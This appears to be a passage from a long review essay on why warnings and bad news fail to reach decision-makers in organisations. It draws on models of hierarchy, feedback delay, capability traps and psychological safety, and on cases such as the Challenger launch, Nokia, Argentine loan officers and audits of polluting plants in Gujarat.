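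In a numerical version, the decision-maker has one hour for meetings and the workers spend four hours with each other. Each worker's reading has an average squared error of 1, and an hour with a clear speaker adds another 1. If both workers speak clearly, the decision-maker's error is 1.50 with separate meetings and 1.56 with the vertical structure. Perry proves that separate meetings are always more accurate when workers communicate equally well, however long the workers talk to each other. In the vertical structure, the intermediary hears the other worker imperfectly, and the decision-maker then hears the intermediary imperfectly.

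When the second worker is a specialist whose explanations are three times as noisy, a decision-maker who must meet people separately does best to spend the whole hour with the clear speaker and ignore the specialist. This leaves an error of 2.00. In the vertical structure, the clear speaker can spend four hours working out what the specialist means, and the error falls to 1.76. This is a good argument for putting a manager between a busy executive and engineers who are hard to follow. The argument is weaker if the manager has a conflict of interest, such as a promise to ship by June, because Perry leaves such conflicts out.

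In a larger flat team, the decision-maker has less time for each person, but in a larger vertical team, the intermediary also has to divide his time among more colleagues. Perry finds that the larger the team, the more staff time is needed to make the vertical structure worthwhile. An overloaded executive can also have some benefit for a flat team. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she has to approve some poor proposals, but her subordinates have more reason to investigate because she is less likely to overrule them.

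Intermediaries usually send up summaries, which lose detail. *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (Vayanos, 2003) includes this loss in a model of an organization that assembles an investment portfolio. In that model, the best structure is still a hierarchy, typically one in which each manager has a single subordinate.

Summaries can even improve decisions further up, by making managers less willing to approve whatever they receive. Suppose that an alarm is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that the engineer, the team lead and the department manager each run a test that is right 70 percent of the time. The department manager's test indicates that the alarm is unsafe, but her file contains two favorable tests. She should still think it 70 percent likely that the alarm is safe, so she signs. Since she would have signed whatever the result of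 her own test, the vice president learns nothing new from her signature.

Suppose the team lead sends the department manager only his recommendation, and she knows that he recommends shipping unless both tests are bad. A recommendation to ship may then rest on one good test and one bad one. She should now think there is a 57 percent chance that the alarm is unsafe, so she objects, and the vice president learns what her test found. But she has less information than the full file would have given her, so the company gains only if the managers above her make good use of her independent opinion.

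### What flat structures risk

In a flat company, people often hear their colleagues' opinions before they give their own. An engineer with one bad test result, who has just heard two colleagues report good ones, has reason to doubt hers. She may reasonably go along with them, but then nobody learns about the bad result. The next engineer hears three people agree and has even more reason to doubt his own evidence. Wanting to look capable in front of colleagues may add to the pressure. A committee whose members follow the first speaker has the error rate of one person, however many people vote. It would do better to collect written opinions before anyone speaks.

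A flat structure can also leave nobody responsible for taking warnings to someone with the power to act on them. Game theorists call the resulting problem the volunteer's dilemma. Several engineers notice a fault, and each wants it reported but would prefer that someone else do it. Suppose reporting would hurt each engineer one-tenth as much as having nobody report. If they all reason alike, they settle on a rate of silence at which each faces a 10 percent chance that nobody else will report. With two engineers, each stays silent 10 percent of the time, and both do so 1 percent of the time. With six, each stays silent 63 percent of the time, and all six do so 6 percent of the time. The company can avoid this by making one engineer responsible for reporting faults to the division head. But if she also decides which of her colleagues' concerns to pass on, the company has added a layer of hierarchy.

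## The learning view of delayed consequences

The division head has to decide how far to believe a warning, however many layers it passes through. In Crawford and Sobel's model, she knows the engineer's bias exactly and discounts for it. A real executive would have to learn the bias by comparing past reports with what happened afterwards. If faulty pumps fail within weeks, she will soon notice how often "all is well" was wrong, but if they take ten years to fail, she has no outcomes to compare the reports with in the meantime.

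On the learning view, delays like this let bad reporting last for years, even among people who want the truth. When results come late, it is hard to tell which action caused them. People have often changed jobs before anyone discovers that their reports were wrong, and everyone can take a long quiet period as proof of safety.

### Tracing results to actions

Suppose the pump company chooses thorough, standard or light testing each quarter. If each choice affects only that quarter's failures, the company has three options to learn about. If failures depend on this quarter's choice and the previous one, there are nine combinations, and each additional quarter of delay triples the number. A two-year delay produces 19,683 combinations (3⁹), but the company makes only 40 such choices in a decade.

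In *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, Rahmandad (2008) simulated organizations whose actions paid off after a delay. Each organization chose among three actions every period. The best strategy was to spend the length of the delay repeating an action that earned nothing, then switch to another that collected the whole payoff. The organizations kept a running estimate of what each action was worth in each position, as defined by their recent history. They revised it using the payoff they had just received and their estimate of what their new position was worth. At first they did not know that the intermediate positions were valuable, so they often gave up on the best strategy before it paid off.

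With each extra period of delay, the organizations took about 2.6 times as long to settle on a strategy. Even when Rahmandad tuned the learning rule to suit each delay, 76 percent of them found the best strategy with a delay of one period, 30 percent with two, 5.5 percent with three and 1.3 percent with six. The others settled into inferior routines that seemed to work. In a sample of ten organizations facing the same problem, the routines varied widely and only one was the best available. Two pump makers could similarly hold opposite beliefs about testing, each supported by years of experience.

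Long experimentation largely solved the problem. When the organizations spent the first 60 percent of their time choosing at random among actions they had tried, at least 84 percent of them found the best strategy at every delay up to six periods. But the runs with the longest delay lasted 24,000 periods, or 6,000 years of quarterly decisions. A pump maker also can't ethically choose at random how carefully to test its devices.

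The number of combinations is often less of a problem than it is for Rahmandad's organizations, which know nothing about why their actions work. An engineer who understands how an aging battery affects the alarm can rule out most combinations without trying them. But a little knowledge can also mislead. In the simulations from *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, agents searched a labyrinth for a treasure, and those with only a few clues sometimes did worse than those with none, because they learned to head for the places their clues covered even when this took them out of their way. A company whose safety checklist covers a few known hazards could make the same mistake.

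The same growth appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a program facing a delay must track the last situation it observed and every action it has taken since, so the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the delay.

### Misjudging how long results take

People may cope with a delay if they know how long it is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four ways of learning to divide resources among activities. All four reliably found the best division when delays were absent or short and when the decision-maker judged their length correctly. Learning slowed sharply when the decision-maker misjudged the length, and many simulated decision-makers kept changing course or settled on a poor division.

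*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, gives more detail. It compares four ways of learning, using the example of a plant manager who divides his workers' time among production, maintenance and process improvement. The simplest repeats whatever has gone well. The most sophisticated starts with the correct formula for output and only estimates its parameters from the data. Without delays, all four came within about 6 percent of the best possible output. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the manager still believed it was immediate. At long delays, all four did worse than choosing a random division of time and keeping it, which achieved 74.5 percent of the best possible output.

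Suppose the manager expects an improvement program to raise output in three months, but it takes a year. After three months output is down, because workers have spent time on the program instead of on production. He decides the program has failed and moves people back to production. Output rises, which seems to prove him right, so he makes further cuts. Eventually neglect starts to reduce output, and he stops where any change seems to make things worse. He believes he has found the best balance, although he is spending far too little on maintenance and improvement.

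This manager never questions his estimate of the delay, though a real one might. Rahmandad and colleagues leave that possibility to later research but doubt that questioning the estimate would be easy. A manager who thinks he has found the best policy has no reason to look for an error in his assumptions. They also point out that a correct estimate isn't always enough. A manager who knows that today's output reflects his decisions of three months ago learns how he should have changed those decisions, but he may have changed them several times since.

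### Two years without an accident

Even if a company can trace a failure to a false report, the person who made the report may have left. Suppose a manager reports on his first day that a faulty alarm is safe, and stays for two years. If harm surfaces at a constant rate, after an average of D years, the chance that it surfaces before he leaves is 1 − exp(−2/D). The last column of the table is for a division head who starts out thinking an alarm is equally likely to be faulty or safe, and then sees two years pass without an accident.

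| Average delay | Chance that harm surfaces within two years | Chance of a fault after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1 year | 86% | 12% |
| 2 years | 63% | 27% |
| 5 years | 33% | 40% |
| 10 years | 18% | 45% |
| 30 years | 6% | 48% |

If the harm takes three months on average to surface, the manager will almost certainly have to answer for his report. If it takes ten years on average, there is an 82 percent chance that it will surface after he leaves. If he makes the report halfway through his two years, the chance that the harm surfaces while he is still there falls from 18 to about 10 percent. If the fault gets worse as batteries age, as the engineer suspects, even less of the harm will appear in the first two years than the constant rate used here implies.

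Suppose that every manager in turn makes the same false report. With a ten-year delay, 82 percent of the accidents during any manager's tenure will eventually come from his predecessors' reports. A newcomer who reports honestly will still see about four-fifths as many accidents during his tenure as one who doesn't. If the company judges managers by their accident records, it will have trouble telling the two apart.

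This can happen even when managers are honest. A manager who believes the alarm is safe will probably leave with a clean record, never learn that he was wrong, and take the same judgment to a more senior job.

The division head can make a similar mistake without changing jobs. If faults take three months to surface on average, she can be almost certain after two quiet years that the alarm is safe. If they take ten years on average, two quiet years should lower her estimate of the risk only from 50 to 45 percent. But if she wrongly believes the average is three months, she will become almost certain that the alarm is safe on evidence that barely supports it. When a whole workplace comes to accept warning signs in this way, sociologists call it the normalization of deviance.

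Quiet periods also damage the credibility of people who gave accurate warnings. With a ten-year delay, there is an 82 percent chance that no accident will have happened two years after an engineer correctly reports the fault. By then, her colleagues may regard her report as a false alarm and pay less attention to her next one.

### The capability trap

Neglect can be even more misleading than a quiet period with no sign of trouble, because it may improve results at first. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes a "capability trap" in which workers who are behind on their targets skip maintenance and training to produce more. Output rises at once, while the equipment and procedures deteriorate slowly. When output later falls, workers have even less time for maintenance, so they skip more of it.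 In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) call the time before the damage becomes visible a "grace period".

An invented example shows why early cuts look harmless. A factory has 100 unsolved problems, such as worn parts and wrong settings. Four new ones appear each month and the maintenance team fixes ten, so the total falls by six. Management cuts the team, which now fixes five a month. The total still falls, by one a month, and the factory has more people for production. Encouraged, management cuts the team again, and it fixes three a month. The total now rises by one a month, but nobody is likely to notice for some time.

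Managers can also draw the wrong conclusion about their workers. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers pressure each worker for six more hours of production a week. Workers find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. The managers don't see the cuts to training and improvement, so they think the pressure produced six extra hours of work when it produced only two. They conclude that the workers had been slacking and press harder the next time output falls.

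Workers under this pressure have good reason to conceal problems. At the division of a US carmaker that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called their weekly progress review the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule even when far behind. Managers often responded by telling engineers they had less time than they did. The engineers then took shortcuts that created new errors. Engineers at another firm had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution."

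The carmaker also ran two improvement programs under the same executive, one with a short delay before results and one with a long delay. Repenning and Sterman conducted 64 interviews about them. The first program aimed to reduce the time a product spent in the factory. Production took less than a month, so results came quickly, and the average time fell from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The second aimed to speed up product development, where projects took more than three years. It missed most of its goals, and none of the engineers interviewed thought it had made a material difference to their work. Technology, staff and the organization changed during those years, so it would have been hard to credit any gains to the program.

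The two programs had the same leader, which makes this comparison better than most, but it covers only two programs in one company. Repenning and Sterman chose them because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, and most of their information came from people's recollections. The development program also had problems unrelated to delay. Engineers started without computers powerful enough for the new design software, and when better machines arrived, the rest of the company couldn't use the files produced on them.

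*Making the Numbers?* (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) suggests that whether neglect leads to collapse depends on how strong a firm is when it starts cutting corners. In the model, a firm above a critical threshold can sacrifice long-term investment to smooth its earnings with little harm, but below the threshold the same behavior can start an accelerating decline. Managers who have cut corners safely several times may therefore have learned to rely on a practice that becomes dangerous when their firm weakens. The model concerns earnings, but *The Capability Trap* applies the earlier theory to physical safety and suggests that it helps explain the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

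### Whether someone has to gain

A defender of the incentive view could accept all this and still deny that delay distorts reports. They would say that delay leaves people ignorant, but that ignorant people with nothing to gain should raise false alarms about as often as they miss real dangers. The engineers in the liar's club knew they were late. Delay let engineers get away with hiding serious design problems for longer, but by Repenning and Sterman's own account, they hid them because they feared retribution from managers.

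Learning theorists can reply that in the plant-manager simulations, nobody has a reason to hide information. A single decision-maker sees output accurately and immediately, wants to maximize it, and still ends up confidently wrong. His errors also lean toward undervaluing precautions, because precautions take time now and bring benefits later, and someone who underestimates that delay will tend to undervalue them. People who learn from experience in this way can become too relaxed about risk without anyone rewarding them for it.

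This is a good answer to the claim that ignorance produces only random errors. But the simulations contain no reports, so they show how a manager could come to believe a reassuring report but don't explain why an engineer who knows better would write one. To explain deliberate silence, the learning view still has to assume that somebody benefits from the silence.

Repenning and Sterman argue that delay helps determine who gets rewarded. Someone who prevents a crisis gets little credit, while someone who rescues a failing project is treated as a hero. One project leader told them that he had risen in the company by delivering programs under difficult conditions. They expect such people to reach senior management and promote others like themselves, so that over time the company rewards rescue more and prevention less. If so, delay creates part of the incentive to keep quiet about slow-moving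 risks. They base their argument on interviews and observation and don't measure the size of the effect.

The two views lead to different remedies. Moving the engineer's annual review to another office may help if she is afraid to report the fault, but it won't help if two years without an incident have convinced her that there is no fault. In that case the company needs earlier evidence, for instance from testing the alarm with artificially aged batteries or collecting reports of near misses. It could also tell managers how long faults usually take to surface, though *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* cites experiments in which people handled delays badly even with full information about the task.

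## The culture view of silence

The culture view is that fear, status and habit explain more of people's silence than reporting lines do. Moving the test engineer's annual review to another office protects her only if the review is what she fears. She may instead expect her teammates to call her a troublemaker, or remember what happened to the last person who held up a product. After a few years of keeping quiet, she may hardly think of speaking up.

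People are reluctant to deliver bad news to anyone, a tendency psychologists call the mum effect. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, review research suggesting that hierarchy makes this reluctance stronger. Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the term organizational silence for the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In *Sounds of Silence*, they picture a chief executive who walks around naked while his staff praise his clothes and discuss the truth only in private. They argued that employees pick up the belief by trading stories and watching what happens to colleagues. A belief that spreads this way could outlast the boss who first gave employees reason to hold it.

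The opposite condition is psychological safety, a term associated with the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson. It means that team members do not expect to be punished or humiliated for admitting a mistake or raising a concern.

### Better wards with more recorded errors

In 1996, Edmondson reported that well-led hospital units had more drug errors on record, though she had expected them to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes the study. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting both preventable harm and errors that could have caused harm. In a separate survey, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units.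 Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly tended to have more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that nurses in the two units with the most reported mistakes said documenting mistakes was normal and they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager.

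Edmondson found that the better-led units did not have more of the drug reactions that nobody could have prevented. They should have had more if their higher recorded error rates came from sicker patients who needed more drugs. Errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them correlated strongly with the manager's coaching (0.79). For errors that the chart review also found, the correlation was only 0.31, which could easily be chance with eight units. However, a direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rates, which could also be chance. Nobody knows how many errors each unit really made, so the data can't show whether open units are safer.

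Report counts can therefore mislead a hospital about its own progress. Suppose staff on a ward make 20 errors per thousand patient days and report a fifth of them, for a recorded rate of 4. If a new manager cuts errors by a quarter and persuades staff to report half of the rest, the recorded rate will rise to 7.5, and the ward will appear to have become almost twice as dangerous under her management.

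### What forty employees kept to themselves

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students, and 34 of them recalled at least one important concern that they had felt unable to raise with a superior. They most often mentioned the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent) and problems with how the organization worked or performed (35 percent). One in five mentioned ethics or fairness. Few of the examples involve physical danger, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety warnings. One man at a nonprofit, however, said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research.

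The table lists their reasons, and most people gave more than one. The last column is a rough judgment of how much it would help if someone other than the boss evaluated them.

| Reason for silence | Share who gave it | Would a separate evaluator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% | Little |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Partly |
| Hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 30% | Unclear |
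| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | Partly |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% | Little |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | A lot |
| Concern about hurting someone else | 20% | Little |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% | Partly |

Decoupling mainly addresses the fear of punishment, which fewer than a quarter of the respondents mentioned. But the fear of being labelled also has a lot to do with careers. Milliken et al. describe how coworkers may stop trusting a "troublemaker", leave her out of discussions and cooperate with her less, until her work suffers. By then, even a separate evaluator who judged her fairly on results would mark her down.

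The interviews can't show how many people blamed hierarchy, because the 30 percent who blamed their organization include those who pointed to its culture as well as its structure. Respondents may also have underestimated structure, since a boss's temper is easier to notice than reporting lines. They were young, relatively inexperienced, and relying on memory. But their silence seems to have been partly collective. Twenty-six of the 34 who had kept quiet indicated that coworkers knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Several had learned to be careful by watching what happened to someone else.

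### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought the disaster was a typical case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official inquiry seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures.

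People at NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), in a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, traces how this happened with the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When hot gas unexpectedly eroded the seals, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, partly because they wrongly believed that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. After that, they treated further erosion as expected behavior and each safe return as evidence of a safety margin. NASA had put the joint in its most serious risk category, but later downgraded it on the grounds that it had a backup. In the month before the Challenger launch, NASA marked the problem as closed in its reporting system.

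The safe return of all 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each mission had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, all 24 would still have returned safely more than a third of the time.

In January 1985, a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring seal and reached the second. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work got low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A year later, with freezing weather in the forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. They had a worrying pattern from past flights but no test data to prove the danger. NASA had by then come to see erosion as an acceptable risk, so it was up to the engineers to make the case against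 launching.

NASA's booster manager, Larry Mulloy, asked Thiokol to reconsider. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. By McEntire's account, senior vice president Jerry Mason told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund withdrew the objection, and the shuttle launched at a temperature of 36°F.

The Challenger launch decision is a better example of shared habits of judgment than of silence, since the engineers objected formally and NASA heard them. Vaughan says in *Astronomy* that the managers were as surprised as everyone else by the accident, because they thought it was safe to fly. Many of the engineers had thought so too for years, so a confidential hotline would probably have carried reassurances from them as well as from everyone else.

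Structure explains more than culture does about the night before the launch. NASA was Thiokol's customer, so Thiokol was warning the organization that decided its future business, which is evaluation coupling between companies. Lund also had to answer to a senior vice president who wanted him to think like a manager. Vaughan herself gives structure a large role. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she described poor communication within layers of the agency as "structural secrecy". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces NASA's habits to tight budgets and launch schedules that the White House and Congress had helped to impose. If so, the culture that accepted erosion was partly a product of those pressures. But they don't fully explain it, because NASA halted launches for other faults that it recognized as serious.

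### Fear at Nokia

Managers at the Finnish phone maker Nokia kept quiet. The company's share of the world smartphone market fell from 49 percent in 2007 to 34 percent in 2010 as it failed to produce a convincing rival to the iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) uses 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to investigate why.

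Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch. They feared competitors and investors, and pressed their staff to develop touch-screen phones faster. Middle managers feared the leaders and one another, and agreed to deadlines they privately doubted. One recalled supervisors telling staff to move the points on a chart before it went to senior executives. A top manager said products came out one or two years late, though people always spoke of them as a month or two away. Because release always seemed so close, the leaders never started improvements that would have taken six months.

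Missing channels can't explain this, because the software units dealt with top managers directly, both formally and informally. Nor did everyone act out of calculated self-interest. One middle manager knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist. This is hard to reconcile with the incentive models, in which people speak up if they expect to lose by staying silent. In follow-up conversations, 22 of 27 informants confirmed that they had meant fear as an emotion, not as shorthand for a calculation.

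But the managers had good reason to be afraid. One said that when he refused to promise the impossible, someone else always promised it, and his own responsibilities were cut. Product teams won resources by promising early delivery, and frequent reorganizations forced people to reapply for their jobs. Finland had few comparable employers to move to. One software leader who had already earned millions spoke bluntly to top managers, as the incentive view would predict of someone with little to lose, though they sidelined him. Vuori and Huy write that the fears had "largely a structural rather than personal origin". Nokia's former chief executive, who stayed on as chairman, was notorious for shouting at people, but shouting is more frightening from someone with the power to end careers.

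Other companies have built fear into their personnel rules. *Critical upward communication* (Tourish) describes the "rank and yank" system at the American energy company Enron, under which employees with poor ratings could lose their jobs. As many as half the staff may have been at risk at any one time. If employees said little to their superiors, calling this a culture of fear would describe the system's result without explaining it.

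Fear alone may not have been enough to mislead Nokia's leaders. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened his middle managers at Apple, but he knew the iPhone's technology well enough that they could hardly deceive him about it. Nokia's top managers had little software expertise and had to take progress reports on trust. In the incentive view's terms, the reports were cheap talk at Nokia and much less so at Apple. But the comparison relies on published accounts of Apple rather than interviews there.

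The Nokia interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, after the failure, and managers may have attributed false reports to fear because it is a more flattering explanation than ambition. Documents from the time, including a 2007 news article about fear among Nokia's employees, offer some support for the fear explanation. But this is one company that failed, and culture and incentives both encouraged its managers to stay silent, so the case can't show which mattered more.

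### Whether new habits last

The effects of norms and incentives would be easier to separate at a company that changed its norms but not its incentives. McEntire expects candor at such a company to improve only for a while, and to fade faster where the pressure from the unchanged incentives is stronger. He argues that employees perform the new values while promotions still go to people who satisfy their superiors, and that those who adopt the new values most visibly are often those who were best at performing the old ones. A simulation in *Dynamics of organizational culture* (Ellinas, Allan and Johansson, 2017) suggests that an organization can look more united in its culture while its members' own beliefs become less consistent.

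McEntire cites failure rates of 60 to 80 percent for organizational change programs as evidence, but these rates don't test his prediction. He would need to show that programs fail more often when pay and promotion stay the same, and that failed programs improve things at first, before the gains fade.

Training people to speak up would be a better test, because it teaches a specific behavior and can leave pay and promotion unchanged. But counting reports before and after the training won't show whether the effect lasts. Suppose a factory has 60 old faults that nobody has mentioned, and 20 new ones appear each year. If the training gets workers to report every fault and the factory fixes them all, workers will file 80 reports in the first year and 20 in the second. The training will seem to have worn off, even though workers are still reporting every fault. A researcher could instead stage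 the same mistake for trained and untrained staff, such as a senior doctor ordering a wrong dose in a simulation, and count how many object a month after the training and again after a year. To show whether incentives make the effect last, some hospitals would also have to change how they promote people.

Both sides should expect training to fade if managers punish the first people who use it, since employees learn from what happens to their colleagues. If managers respond well but the incentives stay the same, candor should last on the culture view, but on McEntire's view the managers will eventually slip back because their own careers still depend on shipping by June.

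Nokia's later history gives the culture view some support. In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) studied the company's change of direction between 2007 and 2013. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, a new board appointed in 2012 set new norms for discussion and got top managers to voice opinions they had suppressed. But the new board members and the company's crisis are the kind of outside shock that McEntire says recovery requires. The study also ends in 2013, so it can't show whether the candor lasted.

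Structural changes can also be weakened or reversed. NASA reorganized after the Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that management had undone many of the changes by the time the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. An organization that replaces a values campaign with a new reporting line still has to stop later managers from weakening the new line.

### Different candor under the same structure

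Culture theorists can also point out that people under the same structure differ widely in candor. Edmondson found large differences between units of the same hospital, which presumably had much the same rules and layers of management. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she attributes these differences to small work groups of about four to 20 people, and to particular doctors and nurse managers. Nurse managers in the closed units tended to wear business suits and treat mistakes as misbehavior, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. She says this is "not an 'organizational culture' effect", so the evidence supports attention to individual managers more than a hospital-wide campaign.

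Later research also suggests that the immediate boss affects whether employees speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this feeling had significantly less effect on people who saw their supervisor as open to input. A low position in the hierarchy may therefore matter less when the boss is open to input.

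Defenders of decoupling would argue that if candor depends on one nurse manager's temperament, nurses need another way to report. Edmondson's units had something like this for six months, while investigators collected confidential reports. Even then, the errors that people volunteered correlated more closely with the nurse manager's coaching than other errors did. Nurses under harsh managers may not have trusted a temporary arrangement with strangers. They may also not have recognized some errors, because nobody on their ward talked about them.

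## Does separating reporters from their evaluators make reports more accurate?

Nobody could compare the reports from Edmondson's nurses with the true number of errors, but reports about loans and factory smoke are easier to check. A borrower either repays or defaults, and a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney a few days later. The best evidence on separating reporters from their evaluators comes from settings like these. It is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a bank in Argentina got more accurate reports without changing who evaluated anyone, while an experiment in India changed the evaluator, the pay and the amount of checking all at once.

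### Loan officers who expect a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. The bank assigned each borrower to one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and also rated the firm's risk every month. Officers could choose a rating of 1 (safest), 2 or 3, but had to use 4 or 5 for firms already in default. An officer who downgraded a firm was therefore giving her employer, which decided her career prospects, bad news about her own lending.

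The bank's rules recommended that no officer keep the same borrower for more than three years. During the first two and a half years of a pairing between an officer and a borrower, the chance that it would end in any given month was below 5 percent. Once a pairing had lasted 34 months, the chance that it would end within the next three months was 58 percent.

The bank often moved firms in default to a specialist, so bad news was causing changes of officer as well as resulting from them. Comparing officers who lost a borrower with officers who kept one would therefore have been misleading. The three-year date avoids this problem because it depends only on when the pairing began, and each officer's borrowers reach it at different times. Hertzberg and colleagues also compared each rating with the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month, taken from the central bank's credit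 registry. If a firm was getting into trouble, the other banks should have noticed too.

At the end of the second year, a firm rated 2 was no more likely to default within a year than a firm rated 1, after controlling for the other banks' opinions. At the end of the third year, a firm rated 2 was 28 percentage points more likely to default than a firm rated 1. Officers had been giving risky firms good ratings, and they corrected many of those ratings as the three-year date approached.

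The officers' ratings improved because of what they chose to report, not because they got to know their borrowers better. The ratings had become less informative during the second year, when officers should also have been learning, and the improvement stopped once the three-year date had passed. The improvement was just as large among officers who ended up keeping the borrower, so it did not depend on an officer actually leaving. The bank also had a computer rating that officers could not adjust, calculated from financial statements, collateral and repayment history. That rating became no better at predicting default as the date approached.

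This is good evidence, though it comes from one bank, and only about 300 borrowers had pairings that lasted long enough to count. The numbers are from the 2008 draft. The abstract of the journal version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), reports the same pattern without figures.

### The penalty for being found out

The researchers could not observe officers' pay, so they used the number of firms an officer managed as a measure of her career success. An officer lost about 15 percent of her firms for each downgrade she made in the six months before the three-year date. She lost more if her successor made the downgrade instead. One passage of the draft puts this loss at two to four times as much, another puts it at four to five times, and the draft's regressions give ratios from 2.3 to 4.5. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in her first six months, since nobody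 could blame her for the loan.

An invented example, based on the model in the draft, shows how the prospect of a successor can change whether an officer reports a bad loan. The bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or weak. Good officers make sound loans 70 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent. When a loan has gone bad, a good officer notices 65 percent of the time and a weak one 35 percent. If an officer reports that her own loan has gone bad, the bank will think it 44 percent likely that she is good. It gives her credit for noticing, but the bad loan counts for more. If nobody else will examine the loan and officers generally keep quiet, the bank's estimate stays at 50 percent when she says nothing, so she doesn't report it.

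Now suppose a successor will take over the loan, with an even chance of noticing the problem, and the bank expects officers to report whatever they find. If the successor exposes the loan, the bank will conclude that the first officer made a bad loan and also missed the problem, and its estimate of her will drop to 19 percent. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate will rise to 59 percent. Hiding the problem gives her 39 percent on average and reporting it gives her 44 percent, so she does better to report it.

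Unlike younger officers, those in the oldest quarter, who were over 38, did not change their ratings as the three-year date approached. Downgrades also seemed to have little effect on how many firms they managed afterwards. This fits the theory of career concerns, since the bank had presumably already formed its opinion of them. Another possible explanation is that the bank gave older officers different kinds of borrowers.

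The Argentine study is strong evidence that people suppress bad news when they report to their evaluators, because loan officers who reported bad news lost business. It is much weaker evidence that separating reporters from evaluators would help, because the same bank evaluated the same officers throughout. Their reports improved because a colleague with no stake in the old loans was about to look at them. The improvement was also temporary, and for much of each three-year period the bank could have learned most of what was in its ratings from its competitors.

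### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution can expect to lose the client. The state tried to prevent underreporting by barring audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and by letting the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

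Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would have cost to take and analyze the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not measuring anything. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but independent measurements showed that only 41 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

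The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
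- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

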